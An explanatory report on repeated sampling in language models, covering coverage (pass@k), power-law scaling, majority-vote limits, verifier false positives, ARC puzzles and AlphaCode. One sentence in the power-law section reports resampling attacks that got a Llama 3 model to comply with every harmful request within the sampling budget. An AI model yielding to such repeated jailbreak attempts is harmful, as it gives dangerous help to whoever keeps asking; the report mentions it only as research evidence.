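# Sampling many answers or generating one directly: diversity, coherence and the limits of best-of-n selection in language models

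## What does it mean to draw many answers instead of one?

A large language model usually chooses its words partly by chance, based on probabilities. If it is asked the same question twice, the two answers may differ, and one may be right and the other wrong. In repeated sampling, a user or a program asks the same question tens or thousands of times and submits one of the answers. On programming problems, and on proofs that a computer can check, this method solves far more problems than generating a single answer. On other problems it helps little, and extra answers can even lower the score.

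### How a model writes an answer

Models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, from a vocabulary of roughly ten thousand to a hundred thousand. Given the text so far, the model computes a score for every token, and a formula called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Software picks one token, appends it to the text and feeds the longer text back in to get the next probabilities. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed given the text before it.

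Picking a token is a separate step from computing the probabilities, and it can follow different rules. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, while random sampling picks each token with its computed probability. Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, compares random sampling to throwing a dart at a line of length 1, divided into segments as long as the tokens' probabilities. A token with probability 0.45 takes up 45% of the line, so the dart misses it 55% of the time, even if it is the most probable token. If the most probable token has probability 0.45 at each of seven steps, random sampling picks it every time with probability 0.45^7, or about 0.4%.

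Greedy decoding picks the most probable token at each step, so it can miss the most probable answer overall. Suppose an answer has two tokens. The first is A with probability 0.6 or B with probability 0.4, and the best continuation has probability 0.5 after A and 0.9 after B. Greedy decoding starts with A and produces an answer with probability 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30, missing the answer that starts with B, which has probability 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36. For tasks such as translation, where the input largely fixes the output, *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) still rates greedy decoding's results as satisfactory.

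Temperature (T) controls how random the draw is. It raises every probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. For example, three tokens with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 change to about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02 at T = 0.5, and to about 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19 at T = 2. At T = 1 the probabilities stay the same, and as T approaches 0 sampling turns into greedy decoding. Improbable tokens remain possible at any temperature above 0. Aboulalaâ points out that if implausible tokens together hold 3% of the probability at each step, a text of 500 tokens is almost certain to contain at least one. Many systems therefore also exclude the least probable tokens before drawing, for example by keeping only the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least 0.95.

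Two runs differ because each token is picked at random, and a single different token changes the context for everything after it. Runs can differ even at temperature 0. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from Thinking Machines, describes a test in which researchers drew 1,000 answers at temperature 0 from an open model, Qwen3-235B, to a request about the physicist Richard Feynman, and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens; then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as Queens and 8 as New York City. The answers differed because the load on the server varied. A server handles many requests in one batch, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the hardware adds numbers, so rounding makes the sums differ slightly. When the researchers made the arithmetic independent of batch size, all 1,000 texts were identical. Repeated sampling deliberately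 uses a temperature above 0 to get variety, rather than relying on these rounding differences.

### Two ways to spend computing power on a question

Test-time compute is the computing power used when a trained model answers a question, rather than during training. One main use is longer reasoning, in which the model writes out intermediate steps before answering. Commercial models now let users adjust how much reasoning they do. *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs* (Raschka, 2026) reports that the GPT-5.6 family, which OpenAI released in July 2026, came in three sizes with five or six reasoning-effort settings each. The other main use is sampling more answers to the same question.

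Drawing many answers is easy to combine with more reasoning effort on each one. When ARC Prize, a foundation that runs AI competitions, tested a preview of OpenAI's o3 model, it set the number of samples separately from the reasoning effort. ARC Prize's *We tested every major AI reasoning system. There is no clear winner* reports that, across laboratories, accuracy generally rose and efficiency fell steeply as developers stacked such techniques.

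Sources differ on which form of test-time scaling is most common. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) says it is parallel repeated sampling, whereas Tillman (2026), in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, says adoption has come mainly through long chains of thought. Both may be right, the first about research papers and the second about products. The meaning of "sequential" scaling also varies. In *Parallel Test-Time Scaling for Latent Reasoning Models* (2025) it means longer reasoning, but Rance, Pizzati and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling*, use it for whole attempts that build on earlier answers. Unless stated otherwise, "samples" below are independent, meaning that each attempt starts from the question without using earlier answers.

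### Having a right answer and finding it

Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, split the success of repeated sampling into two parts. Coverage is the share of problems for which at least one of the n sampled answers is correct; researchers also write it pass@n. Selection is the choice of the one answer to submit from the n. (Brown and colleagues speak of "precision", meaning how often one can identify the correct samples.)

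The arithmetic of coverage is short. Take a problem on which each independent try has a 1% chance of being correct. All n tries fail with probability 0.99^n, so at least one succeeds with probability 1 − 0.99^n. For a hundred tries that is 1 − 0.99^100, or 63%. With a chance p per try, the general formula is

coverage = 1 − (1 − p)^n.

But we have to submit a single answer. On average one of the hundred is correct, so an answer picked at random is right 1% of the time, the same as a single try. The other ninety-nine tries help only if we have some way to tell the right answer from the rest.

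Tries are independent if none influences another, but they can still be similar. A model that gives the same wrong answer 95% of the time will produce a hundred independent tries that are nearly all alike. The chance p also applies to a single problem, not a whole benchmark, so two models that both score 1% with single tries can differ widely in coverage after a hundred. If one model has a 1% chance on every problem, a hundred tries raise its coverage to 63%. If the other always solves one problem in a hundred and never solves the rest, its coverage stays at 1% however many answers it produces.

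Selecting from many answers is easiest when there is a verifier, a check that accepts or rejects each answer. Test suites do this for programs, and proof checkers such as Lean do it for formal mathematics. A verifier may be imperfect, and a wrong answer that it accepts is a false positive. Where no verifier exists, a ranker can order the answers by score. The score can come, for example, from a reward model (a network trained to grade answers) or from the probabilities that the language model assigned to its own answers. Best-of-n means drawing n answers and submitting the one with the highest score.

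A majority vote chooses among sampled answers without scoring them. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) proposed it as a replacement for greedy decoding. The method samples many lines of reasoning and submits the most frequent final answer, even if it falls short of a majority. With 40 samples per question, this raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B on a set of school mathematics problems from 56.5% to 74.4%. As the number of samples grows, the vote settles on the modal answer, the one with the highest total probability across all the lines of reasoning that lead to it. Greedy decoding follows a single line and can easily reach a different answer, but the vote helps only on problems where the modal answer is correct.

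An early experiment shows how much the result depends on the selector. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) gave 164 short programming problems to Codex-S, a model trained to write Python functions. One sample per problem solved 37.7% of them. When they drew 100 samples per problem, submitting the one with the highest average token log-probability solved 44.5%, and submitting one from the same pool that passed the tests solved 77.5%. The 77.5% is a measure of coverage, because the tests used to pick the program also defined success. Chen and colleagues describe it as the pick of an oracle that knows the tests in advance.

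They also worked out how to measure coverage properly. Drawing exactly k answers per problem and counting the problems solved gives a noisy number. It is better to draw a larger number n, count the c correct ones, and ask how often a random handful of k from those n would contain at least one correct answer. (In this formula k is the budget of interest and n the total drawn for the measurement.) Writing C(a, b) for the number of ways to choose b things from a, the handful contains no correct answer with probability C(n − c, k) / C(n, k). Hence

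pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

averaged over all problems. Chen and colleagues used n = 200 and k up to 100. If 2 of 200 samples are correct, the estimate for k = 100 is 1 − (100 × 99) / (200 × 199), or 75%.

Putting the observed success rate c/n into the formula for independent tries, which would give 63% in this example, produces estimates that are too low on average. If the true chance per try is 1%, true coverage at a hundred tries is 63%. Over many repeated draws of 200 samples, this method would average about 55%, while the estimator of Chen and colleagues would average 63%. Any single estimate can still be well off, as with the 75% above.

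In their measurements, the best temperature for coverage also depended on the number of samples. For one mid-sized model, it was 0.2 for one sample and 0.8 for a hundred. Coverage doesn't penalize bad samples, so when many are drawn, it is worth accepting more bad ones in return for variety.

### One puzzle, two routes to an answer

In most fields a problem either comes with a verifier or lacks one, so it is hard to separate the effect of checking answers from other differences between, for example, programming and essay questions. The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) is useful because a model can attempt the same puzzle with or without a verifier. François Chollet introduced it in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). An ARC task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, 3.3 on average in the original set, in which a hidden rule turns each input grid into its output grid. The solver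 then gets a new input grid and must construct the output, including its height and width. Grids measure from 1 to 30 cells a side, and each cell has one of ten colours.

A grid earns the point only if every cell is right. Chollet originally allowed three trials per test input, to allow for ambiguous tasks and accidental mistakes. Two guesses are now usual. The 2026 rules in ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* require exactly two grids per test input and give the point if either matches.

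Two collections use this format, ARC-AGI-1 from 2019 and the harder ARC-AGI-2 from 2025. People need about 30 seconds for an ARC-AGI-1 task and about 300 seconds for an ARC-AGI-2 task, according to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), which introduced a successor. The best systems scored above 96% on ARC-AGI-1 in *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey from March, but many of the experiments on sampling used smaller models, for which the puzzles remained hard.

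ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-1 & ARC-AGI-2 Guide* gives an example with two-by-two grids. Each input has one coloured cell on an empty background, and each output is filled with that colour. The coloured cell is at the top left in one example pair and at the bottom left in the other two. In the test input, it is at the bottom right.

A model can answer by writing a program for the rule, a program route that Li, Hu and colleagues (2024) call induction in *Combining Induction and Transduction for Abstract Reasoning*. The software runs each candidate program on the example inputs, discards any that gives a wrong output, and runs the rest on the test input. The example pairs serve as an imperfect verifier, since they can let through false positives. In the tiny puzzle, a program that fills the grid with whatever colour it finds in the left column passes all three examples, but it returns an empty grid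 on the test input, where the left column is empty.

Alternatively, the model can write the answer grid cell by cell, without writing a program first. Li and colleagues call this transduction; this report calls it direct grid output. In their system each cell is one token, so a full-sized grid takes 900 tokens plus the line breaks. Direct grid output always produces an answer, whereas the program route produces none if every candidate fails the examples. But a grid can't be run on the example pairs as a program can, so the pairs can't be used to check it directly.

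A thousand sampled programs can therefore be narrowed to the few that reproduce the examples, but sampled grids cannot be filtered this way and must be sorted by votes or scores. Extra grids may help little because most are copies or near-copies of one another, so the right one never appears. The right grid may also appear but go unrecognised. Why does sampling many answers help less with grids than with programs, and how much of the difference comes from each cause?

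## Why does repeated sampling pay in code and mathematics?

Programs and formal proofs suit repeated sampling because software can check them with little computation. Even if a model solves a problem only once in 500 tries, the user can keep sampling until a try passes and submit that one. The failed tries waste only computing time. With a check this reliable, accuracy equals coverage (the share of problems solved by at least one try), however rare the correct answers are.

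### Proof checkers, tests and answer keys

Lean comes closest to this ideal. The problem is a theorem in Lean's formal language, the model writes a proof in the same language, and Lean accepts the proof only if every step is valid. Anyone running the model can use the same checker that grades the result, so they can stop sampling at the first proof that passes.

Unit tests give a weaker guarantee because they check a program's output only on chosen inputs, so a program can pass and still fail on others. This matters more when correct programs are rare. If one program in 1,000 is correct and one in 100 wrong programs passes the tests, about ten wrong programs pass for every correct one.

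Tests can also reject correct work. Brown and colleagues ran the tests for CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems, on solutions that the dataset lists as correct. Some of these solutions failed on 35 of 122 problems. One cause was that a problem allowed several outputs but its tests accepted only one. They also found that 11.3% of the 300 issues (bug reports and requests from real software projects) in SWE-bench Lite had tests that could pass a solution on one run and fail it on the next.

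Mathematics questions that ask only for a final number usually come with no way to check whether an answer is right. Researchers can compute coverage because they have the answer key, but someone who needs the model to find the answer doesn't have it. On such questions, coverage is an upper limit on accuracy, and Brown and colleagues found that voting and reward models fall well short of it.

### Up to 10,000 attempts per problem

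Much of the later work on coverage starts from experiments that Brown and colleagues published in 2024. They took 128 problems each from two final-answer sets, GSM8K (grade-school word problems) and MATH (harder competition problems). They also used 130 problems from MiniF2F, a set of mathematics problems in formal language, along with CodeContests and SWE-bench Lite. On the first four sets, Meta's Llama 3 models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters generated 10,000 independent answers per problem. On SWE-bench Lite, each attempt is a whole session of reading and editing files, so the researchers stopped at 250 attempts per issue, all generated by DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct.

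Coverage rose on all five sets. With enough attempts, each of these models solved more problems than GPT-4o, a much stronger model at the time, did in a single attempt, on Lean proofs as well as programs. On SWE-bench Lite, the DeepSeek model solved 56% of issues at least once in 250 attempts, while the best single-attempt system at the time solved 43%. Some of the steepest increases came from very small models, such as Google's Gemma-2B and the Pythia family of research models. The table gives examples. Its 27% figure comes from *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026), a later analysis of the same samples.

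| Problems | Model | Coverage, one attempt | Coverage, many attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Lite | DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct | 15.9% | 56% (250 attempts) |
| MATH | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 27% | 98.4% (10,000) |
| MATH | Pythia-160M | 0.27% | 57% (10,000) |
| CodeContests | Gemma-2B | 0.02% | 7.1% (10,000) |

Many of the coverage curves are close to straight lines over long stretches when the number of attempts is plotted on a logarithmic scale. Each tenfold increase in attempts adds a similar number of percentage points, until coverage flattens near 100%. Brown and colleagues fitted the curves with the formula log(coverage) ≈ a × n^b, choosing a and b for each model and task. The fit was good in most cases but visibly off for the 8-billion-parameter model on Lean proofs. The Pythia models solved no CodeContests problems in 10,000 attempts. Brown and colleagues suspect that these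 models saw too little code in training.

Many cheap attempts can beat one expensive attempt. On SWE-bench Lite, with the same supporting software and 2024 prices, five attempts per issue with the DeepSeek model achieved 29.6% coverage (the share of problems solved by at least one attempt) for $10.80 in total. One attempt per issue with GPT-4o solved 24.0% for $39, and one with Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 26.7% for $51. When the amount of computation is fixed, the better model size depends on the task. Brown and colleagues found that the smaller Llama model always had higher coverage than the larger one on GSM8K, MATH and the Lean problems, but the larger model almost always did better on CodeContests. Each sample from the larger model takes roughly nine times as much computation, so it is the better choice only where one of its attempts achieves more than about nine by the smaller model.

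The comparison in dollars overstates the benefit of the five attempts, because it counts an issue as solved if any of them passes the project's tests, and on SWE-bench the model can't use those tests while it works. The lead author's later thesis, Brown (2025), *Systems and Methods for Improving Large Language Models with Increased Inference Compute*, makes this point. A user therefore has to choose between candidate fixes by other means. The best method in the thesis combined votes from tests the model wrote with a model's direct judgement. With ten candidates per issue, it recovered a little over half of the gap between single-attempt accuracy and coverage. The 56% on SWE-bench Lite is also a coverage figure, so only someone who already had good tests for the fix could turn all of it into solved issues.

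### AlphaCode and its successors

DeepMind's AlphaCode had dealt with hidden tests two years earlier. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022) describes a system for programming contests, where the problem statement shows one or two example tests and the organisers keep the rest. AlphaCode could submit at most ten programs per problem, and it chose them in three steps:

1. **Sample.** The model wrote up to a million programs per problem, half in Python and half in C++. To vary them, the developers put random topic tags and difficulty ratings in the prompt.
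2. **Filter.** The system ran every program on the example tests and discarded those that failed, about 99% of the total. On roughly a tenth of the problems nothing passed. On many others thousands of programs remained.
3. **Cluster.** A second model wrote additional test inputs. Nobody knew the right outputs for these, but the system could still group together programs that gave the same outputs. It then submitted one program from each group, starting with the largest.

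Starting with the largest group worked best. According to the developers, this is because programs can be wrong in many different ways, while correct programs tend to behave alike and so end up in the same group. Clustering is therefore a kind of vote in which programs that behave the same way count as the same answer.

The best version of AlphaCode solved 21.0% of the problems in a validation set with 1,000 samples per problem, 26.2% with 10,000, 31.8% with 100,000 and 34.2% with a million. When the developers chose the ten submissions at random instead of by filtering and clustering, extra samples brought no improvement. Even with filtering and clustering, the share of problems solved stayed well below coverage, the share with at least one correct sample. In simulated entries to ten contests on the site Codeforces, AlphaCode's average rank was in the top 54.3% of participants, about the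 middle of the field.

The developers also measured how often programs that passed the tests were wrong. They picked 50 problems for which one of their models had produced a passing program and read one such program for each. With the original tests, 62% of those programs were wrong. After the developers generated many more tests and dropped problems that still had too few, the figure fell to 4%. The same procedure found that 30% of passing programs were wrong on the 164 short Python problems where Codex reached 77.5% coverage. Coverage on older programming benchmarks therefore includes many false positives.

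Coding systems of 2025 and 2026 are usually agents that search a project's files, edit them and run commands over many steps. *SWE-TRACE* (2026) describes the common practice as running several complete attempts and choosing one by executing tests or using a trained verifier model. This takes a lot of compute because each attempt may need many steps, so SWE-TRACE scores possible next actions during an attempt and drops the weak ones early. *From SWE-ZERO to SWE-HERO* (2026) still runs complete attempts, 32 per issue, and uses a verifier model to pick the final fix.

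*Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) reports much smaller gains than Brown and colleagues' 40 points. Several agents work in parallel without communicating, and the model then grades their attempts. With three attempts per issue, this added 1.1 percentage points on SWE-bench Verified (a checked set of 500 issues), 2.4 on SWE-bench Pro and 1.9 on a multilingual version. These gains are in accuracy after choosing among three attempts, whereas the 40 points are a gain in coverage over 250 attempts.

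Recent work also reports coverage, as an upper bound for methods that must choose one answer. *Disagree to Explore, Agree to Commit* (2026) runs four attempts per task and compares several selection rules, such as taking the fix whose text most resembles the others, with an oracle that always picks a correct fix if there is one. In *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (2026), an agent attempted each issue eight times, each time with different opening instructions, and the attempts together solved 305 of the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified. Repeatedly asking the agent to check its own work helped less, since 78 to 85% of those checks changed no code.

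### Why the misses fall so slowly

If each try solves a problem with probability p, the chance that all n tries fail is (1 − p)^n, which falls exponentially with n. When p is 1%, about 69 tries halve this failure rate, and another 69 halve it again. The average failure rate over a benchmark falls much more slowly, roughly as a power of n. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, attributed the slower decline to the spread of p across problems. They confirmed on Brown and colleagues' data that the failure rate on each individual problem falls exponentially.

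This can happen, for example, on a benchmark with four equal groups of problems, where a model's chance of solving a problem per try is 10%, 1%, 0.1% and 0.01% respectively. If the tries are independent, average coverage is 19% after 10 tries, 43% after 100, 68% after 1,000 and 91% after 10,000. With each tenfold increase in tries, the model solves nearly all the remaining problems in one group and more of those in the next, harder group, so coverage rises by a similar amount, 23 to 25 percentage points.

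Real benchmarks show the same effect. Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves 27% of MATH problems per try on average. Iyengar uses the success rate on each problem to calculate 61% coverage after ten tries. Coverage would be 96% (1 − 0.73^10) if every problem were equally hard, but the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

For a general formula, we can replace the four groups with a continuous spread. A common choice for a quantity between 0 and 1 is the Beta distribution, whose density is

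f(p) = p^(α−1) × (1 − p)^(β−1) / B(α, β),

where B(α, β) is the constant that makes the total probability equal 1. The parameter α controls how many problems lie close to p = 0. The smaller it is, the more nearly hopeless problems there are. The average miss rate weights (1 − p)^n by this density:

miss(n) = ∫ (1 − p)^n f(p) dp = B(α, β + n) / B(α, β).

The integral runs from 0 to 1. It is easy to solve because the factor (1 − p)^n only adds n to an exponent that is already there. The constant B can also be expressed through the gamma function Γ, which extends factorials to numbers that aren't whole: B(α, β) = Γ(α)Γ(β) / Γ(α + β). Substituting this gives

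miss(n) = [Γ(α + β) / Γ(β)] × [Γ(β + n) / Γ(α + β + n)].

For large n the second bracket behaves like n^(−α), so

miss(n) ≈ C × n^(−α), with C = Γ(α + β) / Γ(β).

If α and β are both 1, all values of p are equally common, and the share of problems left unsolved after n tries is exactly 1/(n + 1). That is 10% after nine tries and 1% after 99. The exponent is −α because the problems still unsolved after n tries are mostly those with p below about 1/n, and the share of problems with p that low shrinks in proportion to n^(−α).

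Bay and Yearick (2026) derive the same law in *When More Sampling Hurts* and calculate that halving the misses requires multiplying the number of samples by 2^(1/α). This is twice as many samples if α is 1, four times as many if it is 0.5, and sixteen times as many if it is 0.25. On a single problem with p = 1%, by contrast, each halving of the chance of a miss takes another 69 samples.

Schaeffer and colleagues fitted power laws to −log(coverage), which is close to the miss rate when coverage is high, for seven Pythia models on MATH. The exponents ranged from 0.194 for the smallest model to 0.370 for the largest, which has 12 billion parameters. For the largest model, the fitted curve puts coverage at about 87% after 10,000 attempts per problem. If the curve continued, cutting the miss rate from 13% to 7% would mean raising the number of attempts per problem to about 65,000.

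Schaeffer and colleagues proved that the power law appears, under mild conditions, exactly when the density of problems near p = 0 itself follows a power law. One of their examples comes from repeated attempts to make models comply with harmful requests. One Llama 3 model complied with every request within the sampling budget. It had no long tail of near-impossible cases, so its miss rate fell faster than any power law.

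Coverage can also level off below 100%. Bay and Yearick show that if some problems have p = 0, coverage levels off at the share of problems the model can solve at all. This may be true of the Pythia models on CodeContests, but repeated failures can't prove that p = 0. A model with a one in 100,000 chance of solving a problem on each try would still fail all of 10,000 tries about 90% of the time.

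This makes forecasts from small samples risky. The usual method fits a straight line to the early part of the curve on logarithmic axes. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, object that power laws typically hold only for large n, and that some datasets may not follow one at all. The points on the line also come from the same samples, so they aren't independent evidence. Kazdan and colleagues instead fit a Beta distribution to the number of successes on each problem, and they draw more of their samples on the hardest problems, which determine coverage at large sample counts. Their forecasts were much closer to the measured coverage. Brown's formula did reasonably well over shorter extrapolations. In the thesis, it predicted coverage at 10,000 samples from 1,000 with a mean error of 2.5% on every task except the Lean proofs,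 where it did worse.

### How much of this could guessing achieve?

High coverage on final-answer questions may be partly due to luck. Many answers in MATH are small whole numbers, so 1,000 guesses per problem will solve quite a few problems. To measure this effect, Yona, Honovich and colleagues (2025), in *Keep Guessing?*, listed the most frequent answers in MATH's training set and used the same list as guesses for each of the 128 problems that Brown and colleagues had used, without looking at the question. They compared this list with samples from a model, and with a mixture of ten samples and 990 guesses from the list.

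With 1,000 tries per problem, guessing from the list alone found the right answer to 73% of the problems. Llama-3-70B-Instruct reached 97%, and a mixture of its first ten samples with guesses reached 91%, so the first ten samples accounted for 18 of the 24 points by which sampling beat guessing. All the Pythia models did worse than the list. Pythia-160M reached 57% in 10,000 attempts, which is weak evidence of a hidden ability because the list does better in 1,000. On a set of factual questions, the list eventually overtook every sampled model, including a Gemini model, because some types of question have few possible answers.

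The samples support the suspicion that weak models can reach the right answer through faulty reasoning. Yona and colleagues read ten of the largest Pythia model's solutions that ended in the right number and found wrong reasoning in nine. Brown and colleagues had earlier read 105 solutions to GSM8K problems in which Llama-3-8B-Instruct reached the right answer, and judged the reasoning sound in over 90% of them. These results are compatible, since the Llama model is much stronger and the GSM8K questions are easier.

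The comparison is somewhat unfair to sampling because the list holds 1,000 different answers, whereas 1,000 samples contain many repeats, as Yona and colleagues acknowledge. Part of the list's success comes from its variety. But the claim that thousands of samples reveal hidden skill on MATH still doesn't hold, because a strong model shows most of what it can do there in only a few samples.

Guessing is a much weaker explanation for the gains on programs and Lean proofs. No list of a thousand common programs would fix a new bug in a large project, and Yona and colleagues say that their baseline doesn't apply directly to long outputs. Guessing can still succeed where tests are poor. A program that always prints "YES" passes if every test expects "YES", so AlphaCode's developers dropped problems whose tests didn't require at least two different outputs. On SWE-bench Lite, Brown and colleagues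 got similar results after removing the issues with unreliable tests, so those tests don't explain the rise.

Coverage shows that a model can produce an answer that passes a given check within n tries. That is enough for a Lean proof, which is valid even if the model found it by luck. A program that passes its tests is as trustworthy as those tests. A check on a final number ignores the reasoning, so high coverage is weak evidence that the model can solve the problems. Yona and colleagues point out a risk for training as well. Developers often fine-tune a model on its own samples that reach the right answer, and with a weak model, most of those samples may contain faulty reasoning.

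## Why does picking one answer from many stop improving?

Without software to check the answers, extra samples soon stop raising accuracy, even though they include correct answers to more problems. When Brown and colleagues went from 100 to 10,000 samples per MATH problem with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, coverage (the share of problems with at least one correct sample) rose from 82.9% to 98.44%. They tried choosing the answer to submit by majority vote, by best-of-n with a reward model, and by a majority vote weighted by reward-model scores. Over the same range, the most that any of these methods improved accuracy was from 40.50% to 41.41%.

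The reward model scored highly on the reasoning part of a public leaderboard, so it wasn't an obviously bad choice. Votes, pass-or-fail checks and learned rankers all have limits that more samples can't remove, each through a different mechanism.

### Where a vote ends up

Take a single problem. The model gives each possible final answer some fixed probability. Let A be the modal answer, the one with the highest probability, and let B be the runner-up. We can work out what happens to a vote as the number of samples grows:

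1. Each sample is an independent draw, so the share of samples that give a particular answer gets closer and closer to that answer's probability. This is the law of large numbers.
2. Eventually every share lies within half the gap between A and B of its true value. A's share is then above the midpoint between the two probabilities, and every other answer's share is below it, so A wins.
3. With enough samples, then, the vote almost certainly submits A. If A is right, the chance of a right submission approaches 1. If A is wrong, it approaches 0, even if the right answer appears thousands of times.
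4. Averaged over a benchmark, accuracy approaches the share of problems whose modal answer is right.

Bay and Yearick, who give this proof, call the limit the modal ceiling. It doesn't depend on n, so drawing more samples can't raise it.

Suppose a model gives the right answer 30% of the time, one particular wrong answer 40% of the time, and other wrong answers, which rarely repeat, the remaining 30% of the time. If ties are broken at random, the chances are as follows.

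| Samples | A right answer is among them | The vote is right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 7 | 92% | 37% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 11% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | under 0.01% |

When a wrong answer is more common than the right one, a majority vote over a few samples still helps a little, because it rules out answers that rarely appear. After that, only the two most common answers matter, and more samples make the wrong one more likely to win. A benchmark contains some problems like this and others where the right answer is the most common, so its average score can rise and then fall as the number of samples grows.

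The number of samples a vote needs depends mainly on the gap between the two leading answers. In the example, the wrong answer's expected lead is 0.1 × n votes, while chance moves the lead by about 0.83 × √n votes. The two are equal at about 70 samples, or about 7,000 if the gap is one percentage point instead of ten. Bay and Yearick suggest a simpler guide, the "effective number of answers", which is 1 divided by the sum of the squared probabilities. That comes to 4 in this example, far too few samples for the vote to settle. Their guide works better when one answer is well ahead.

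Weighting the votes by a reward model's scores changes the limit but doesn't remove it. Each answer's total grows in proportion to its probability times its average score, so with enough samples, the answer with the largest product wins. In the example, the right answer wins only if its average score is more than a third higher than the leading wrong answer's.

### How often the most common answer is right

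Bay and Yearick also measured the ceiling on published samples. In one set, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a very small model, answered each problem in MATH-500, a 500-problem selection from MATH, 256 times. About 27% of single answers were right. Voting raised accuracy to 45%, with nearly all of the gain in the first 64 samples, while coverage reached 88%. The right answer was therefore missing from the samples on 12% of the problems, and on another 43% it was present but lost the vote. For this model and this number of samples, poor selection caused far more errors than missing answers did.

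The gap was smaller on GSM8K. Llama-3-8B-Instruct got 77% of problems right with a single answer and 87% with voting, while its coverage after 10,000 samples rounded to 100%. Voting raised the 70-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 93% to 97%.

The MATH-500 samples also show how much a vote depends on wrong answers differing from one another. The right answer made up more than half of the samples on only 20% of the problems. More than half of the vote's successes therefore came from problems the model usually got wrong, but where no single wrong answer was as common as the right one. AlphaCode's developers relied on the same pattern when they submitted programs from the largest groups first.

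Voting now adds fewer points on these older benchmarks because newer models leave little room for improvement. Loo (2025), in *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge*, tested two of Google's Gemini 2.5 models. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 98% of MATH-500 problems with one sample, 99.2% with three and 99.6% with fifteen, which used about fifteen times as many tokens as one. The smaller Flash-Lite gained 0.4 percentage points with 20 samples on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several documents. On MATH-500, its accuracy rose up to about ten samples and fell slightly beyond fifteen. In 2022, voting had added almost 18 points for PaLM-540B.

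Loo concludes that voting should be kept for problems that a model can't reliably solve in one attempt. That is sensible advice, but the evidence that accuracy declines is thin. Loo tested Flash-Lite on only 250 questions, so a change of 0.4 points is a single question. A second model also read the samples and chose the final answer, so votes weren't literally counted. And the result for Gemini 2.5 Pro can be read as evidence for voting, since fifteen samples cut its error rate from 2% to 0.4%. It is clearer that each extra point of accuracy takes more samples than the last. One remedy is to stop sampling once the answers agree. Loo cites earlier work in which this reduced the number of samples by a factor of up to 7.9, with almost no loss of accuracy.

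### Checks that let wrong answers through

A verifier can rescue a rare right answer that a vote would ignore, but only if it rejects nearly all the wrong ones. Suppose that each sample is right with probability p, and that the verifier accepts a right answer with probability t and a wrong one with probability f. A sample is then

- right and accepted with probability pt;
- wrong and accepted with probability (1 − p)f.

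Among the accepted answers, the share that are right is therefore

pt / (pt + (1 − p)f).

If 5% of sampled answers are right, and the verifier accepts every right answer and rejects 95% of wrong ones, the share of accepted answers that are right is only 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.0475), or 51%.

The number of samples doesn't appear in this formula either. Drawing more samples makes it more likely that one passes, but doesn't change the chance that an answer that passed is right. For a user who submits the first accepted answer or a random one, Iyengar gives the chance of success after n samples as the share above multiplied by 1 − (1 − s)^n, where s is the chance that a single sample is accepted. With the same numbers, ten samples give 40% coverage and 33% accuracy. Fifty samples give 92% coverage and 51% accuracy, and accuracy stays there as more are drawn.

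A verifier's false positives matter little when there are few samples. With n samples and a false positive rate of f, they lower the chance of success by at most n × f compared with a verifier that makes none. If f is 5%, the loss with two samples is at most ten percentage points. The loss becomes serious as n approaches 1/f.

The formula is easier to use in terms of odds. The odds that an accepted answer is right are

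p / (1 − p) × t / f,

so a verifier multiplies the model's own odds by t/f. Rejecting some right answers does limited harm, because the user can draw more samples. Accepting wrong ones does much more. To make 95% of accepted answers right when p is 5%, a verifier that accepts every right answer can let through only about one wrong answer in 360.

### What false positives do to code

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) ran an early systematic test of this limit in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*. They used HumanEval, the Python problems from the Codex experiments, and a similar set called MBPP. Each has an extended version with many more tests, HumanEval+ and MBPP+. They used the original tests to choose which program to submit and the extended tests to judge whether it was right. In one typical failure, the task was to return only the positive numbers in a list. The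 program also rounded them down to whole numbers, but it passed the original tests because they contained no fractions.

Among programs that passed the original tests, those from weaker models were more likely to be wrong. If a weak model's passing programs are right less often than a strong model's single attempts, the weak model can't catch up, however many samples it generates. This was true of several of the tested models when compared with GPT-4o. Most of the effect came from problems with poor tests. On 70 of the 150 problems kept from HumanEval+, fewer than 90% of the passing programs were right.

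They also found that the share of wrong programs among those submitted rises with the number of attempts allowed. This seems to contradict the formula, in which n plays no part, but the formula describes one problem and a benchmark mixes many. Their figures for Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval show how the two fit together:

- On the easier problems, 58% of the total, 87% of attempts are right.
- On the harder 42%, only 13% of attempts are right.
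- The tests accept every right program and a quarter of the wrong ones.

By the formula, a passing program is right 96% of the time on an easy problem and 37% of the time on a hard one. With one attempt per problem, most passing programs come from easy problems, and 16% of all passing programs are wrong. If the user keeps trying until every problem has a passing program, a larger share come from hard problems, and 28% of all passing programs are wrong.

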